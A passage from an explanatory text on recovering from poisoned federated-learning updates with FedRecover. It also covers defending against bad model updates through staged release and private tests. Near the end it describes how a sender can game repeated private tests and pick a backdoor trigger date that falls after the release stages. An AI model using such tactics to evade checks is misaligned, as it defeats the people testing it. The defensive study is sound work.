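Here $g_i^{\,t}$ is the update that participant $i$ sent in round $t$, $w_t$ is the corrupted model the participant started from, and $\hat w_t$ is the recovered model in the same round. $H_i^{\,t}$ describes how the participant's update changes with the model, and the server estimates it from the stored history. In the small example, the honest participants sent −4 when the parameter was 8, and $H$ is −0.5. In the replay the parameter is 0, so the estimated update is −4 + (−0.5)(0 − 8) = 0, and the parameter stays at its correct value.

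With millions of parameters, the estimates are rough and their errors build up. The server therefore asks the participants for real updates at the start, at regular intervals, near the end, and whenever an estimate looks abnormal. Suppose it does so in rounds 40 to 44, in every tenth round from 50 to 90, and in rounds 96 to 100. It then collects 285 updates over 15 rounds, about a quarter of the work of repeating everything. Cao and colleagues tested the method on four datasets and found that it recovered accurate models with little work from the participants.

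Most of the burden moves to the server, which has to store the records before anyone knows whether it will need them. If each update has a million four-byte numbers, the records for 20 participants over 100 rounds take up 8 gigabytes. For a model with 7 billion two-byte parameters, the same number of participants and rounds would take up 28 terabytes.

To recover in this example, the operator needs to have kept:

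| From | What to keep | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Round 39 or earlier | A copy of the shared model | To have a clean starting point |
| Every round | A signed record of who sent which update | To find participant 7 and the round in which the trouble began |
| Rounds 40 to 100 | All updates and shared models | To replay the training with FedRecover |
| Rounds 40 to 100 | A list of everyone who received the model | To warn them and withdraw their copies |

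Many operators save copies less often or delete old ones to save space. If the server saves a copy every 25 rounds, its last clean copy is from round 25, and the participants have to repeat 75 rounds instead of 61. If it keeps only the ten latest copies, all of them contain the bad update and training has to start over. An operator should keep some old copies for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed. If the operator can't tell when participant 7 turned dishonest, the only safe starting point is a copy from before it joined.

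Keeping these records conflicts with privacy. FedRecover is impossible if the server deletes each update after use, or if secure aggregation hides individual updates from it. The server can still keep old copies of the shared model, but it may be unable to identify which participant to leave out when it repeats the rounds.

### Staged release and private tests

An operator can make recovery from a bad update easier by releasing updates in stages, first to a small group of agents and then to larger ones. With 10,000 agents, the operator might start with 100, go on to 1,000 after a week, and update the rest a week later. If the update causes problems in the first group, only those 100 agents need repair, because the others still run the old version. The delay is a drawback when the update fixes an urgent flaw.

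Recipients can also test an update on their own questions before they install it. They should keep these questions private, because a sender who knew them could train the model to do well only on those. It is most useful to compare the update's answers with those of the version already in use. As with spot-checks of training, rare faults are easy to miss. If an update spoils 1% of the answers that the old version got right, testing 300 of the questions it answered correctly has a 95% chance of revealing the damage. If the update spoils only one in 10,000, the chance is about 3%. A recipient that cares about a rare case, such as an uncommon disease, should therefore test it with a separate set of examples and score that set separately, because a failure there would barely change the overall average.

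Private tests become less reliable with repeated use. A sender who submits many versions and learns each time whether they passed can gradually work out what it takes to pass, so the recipient should reveal as little as possible about the results and replace some of the questions from time to time.

Neither method is likely to expose a backdoor whose trigger doesn't occur. For example, an attacker can choose a trigger date well after the last stage of the release. The recipient can test for a date trigger by running the agent on an isolated machine with the clock set forward.
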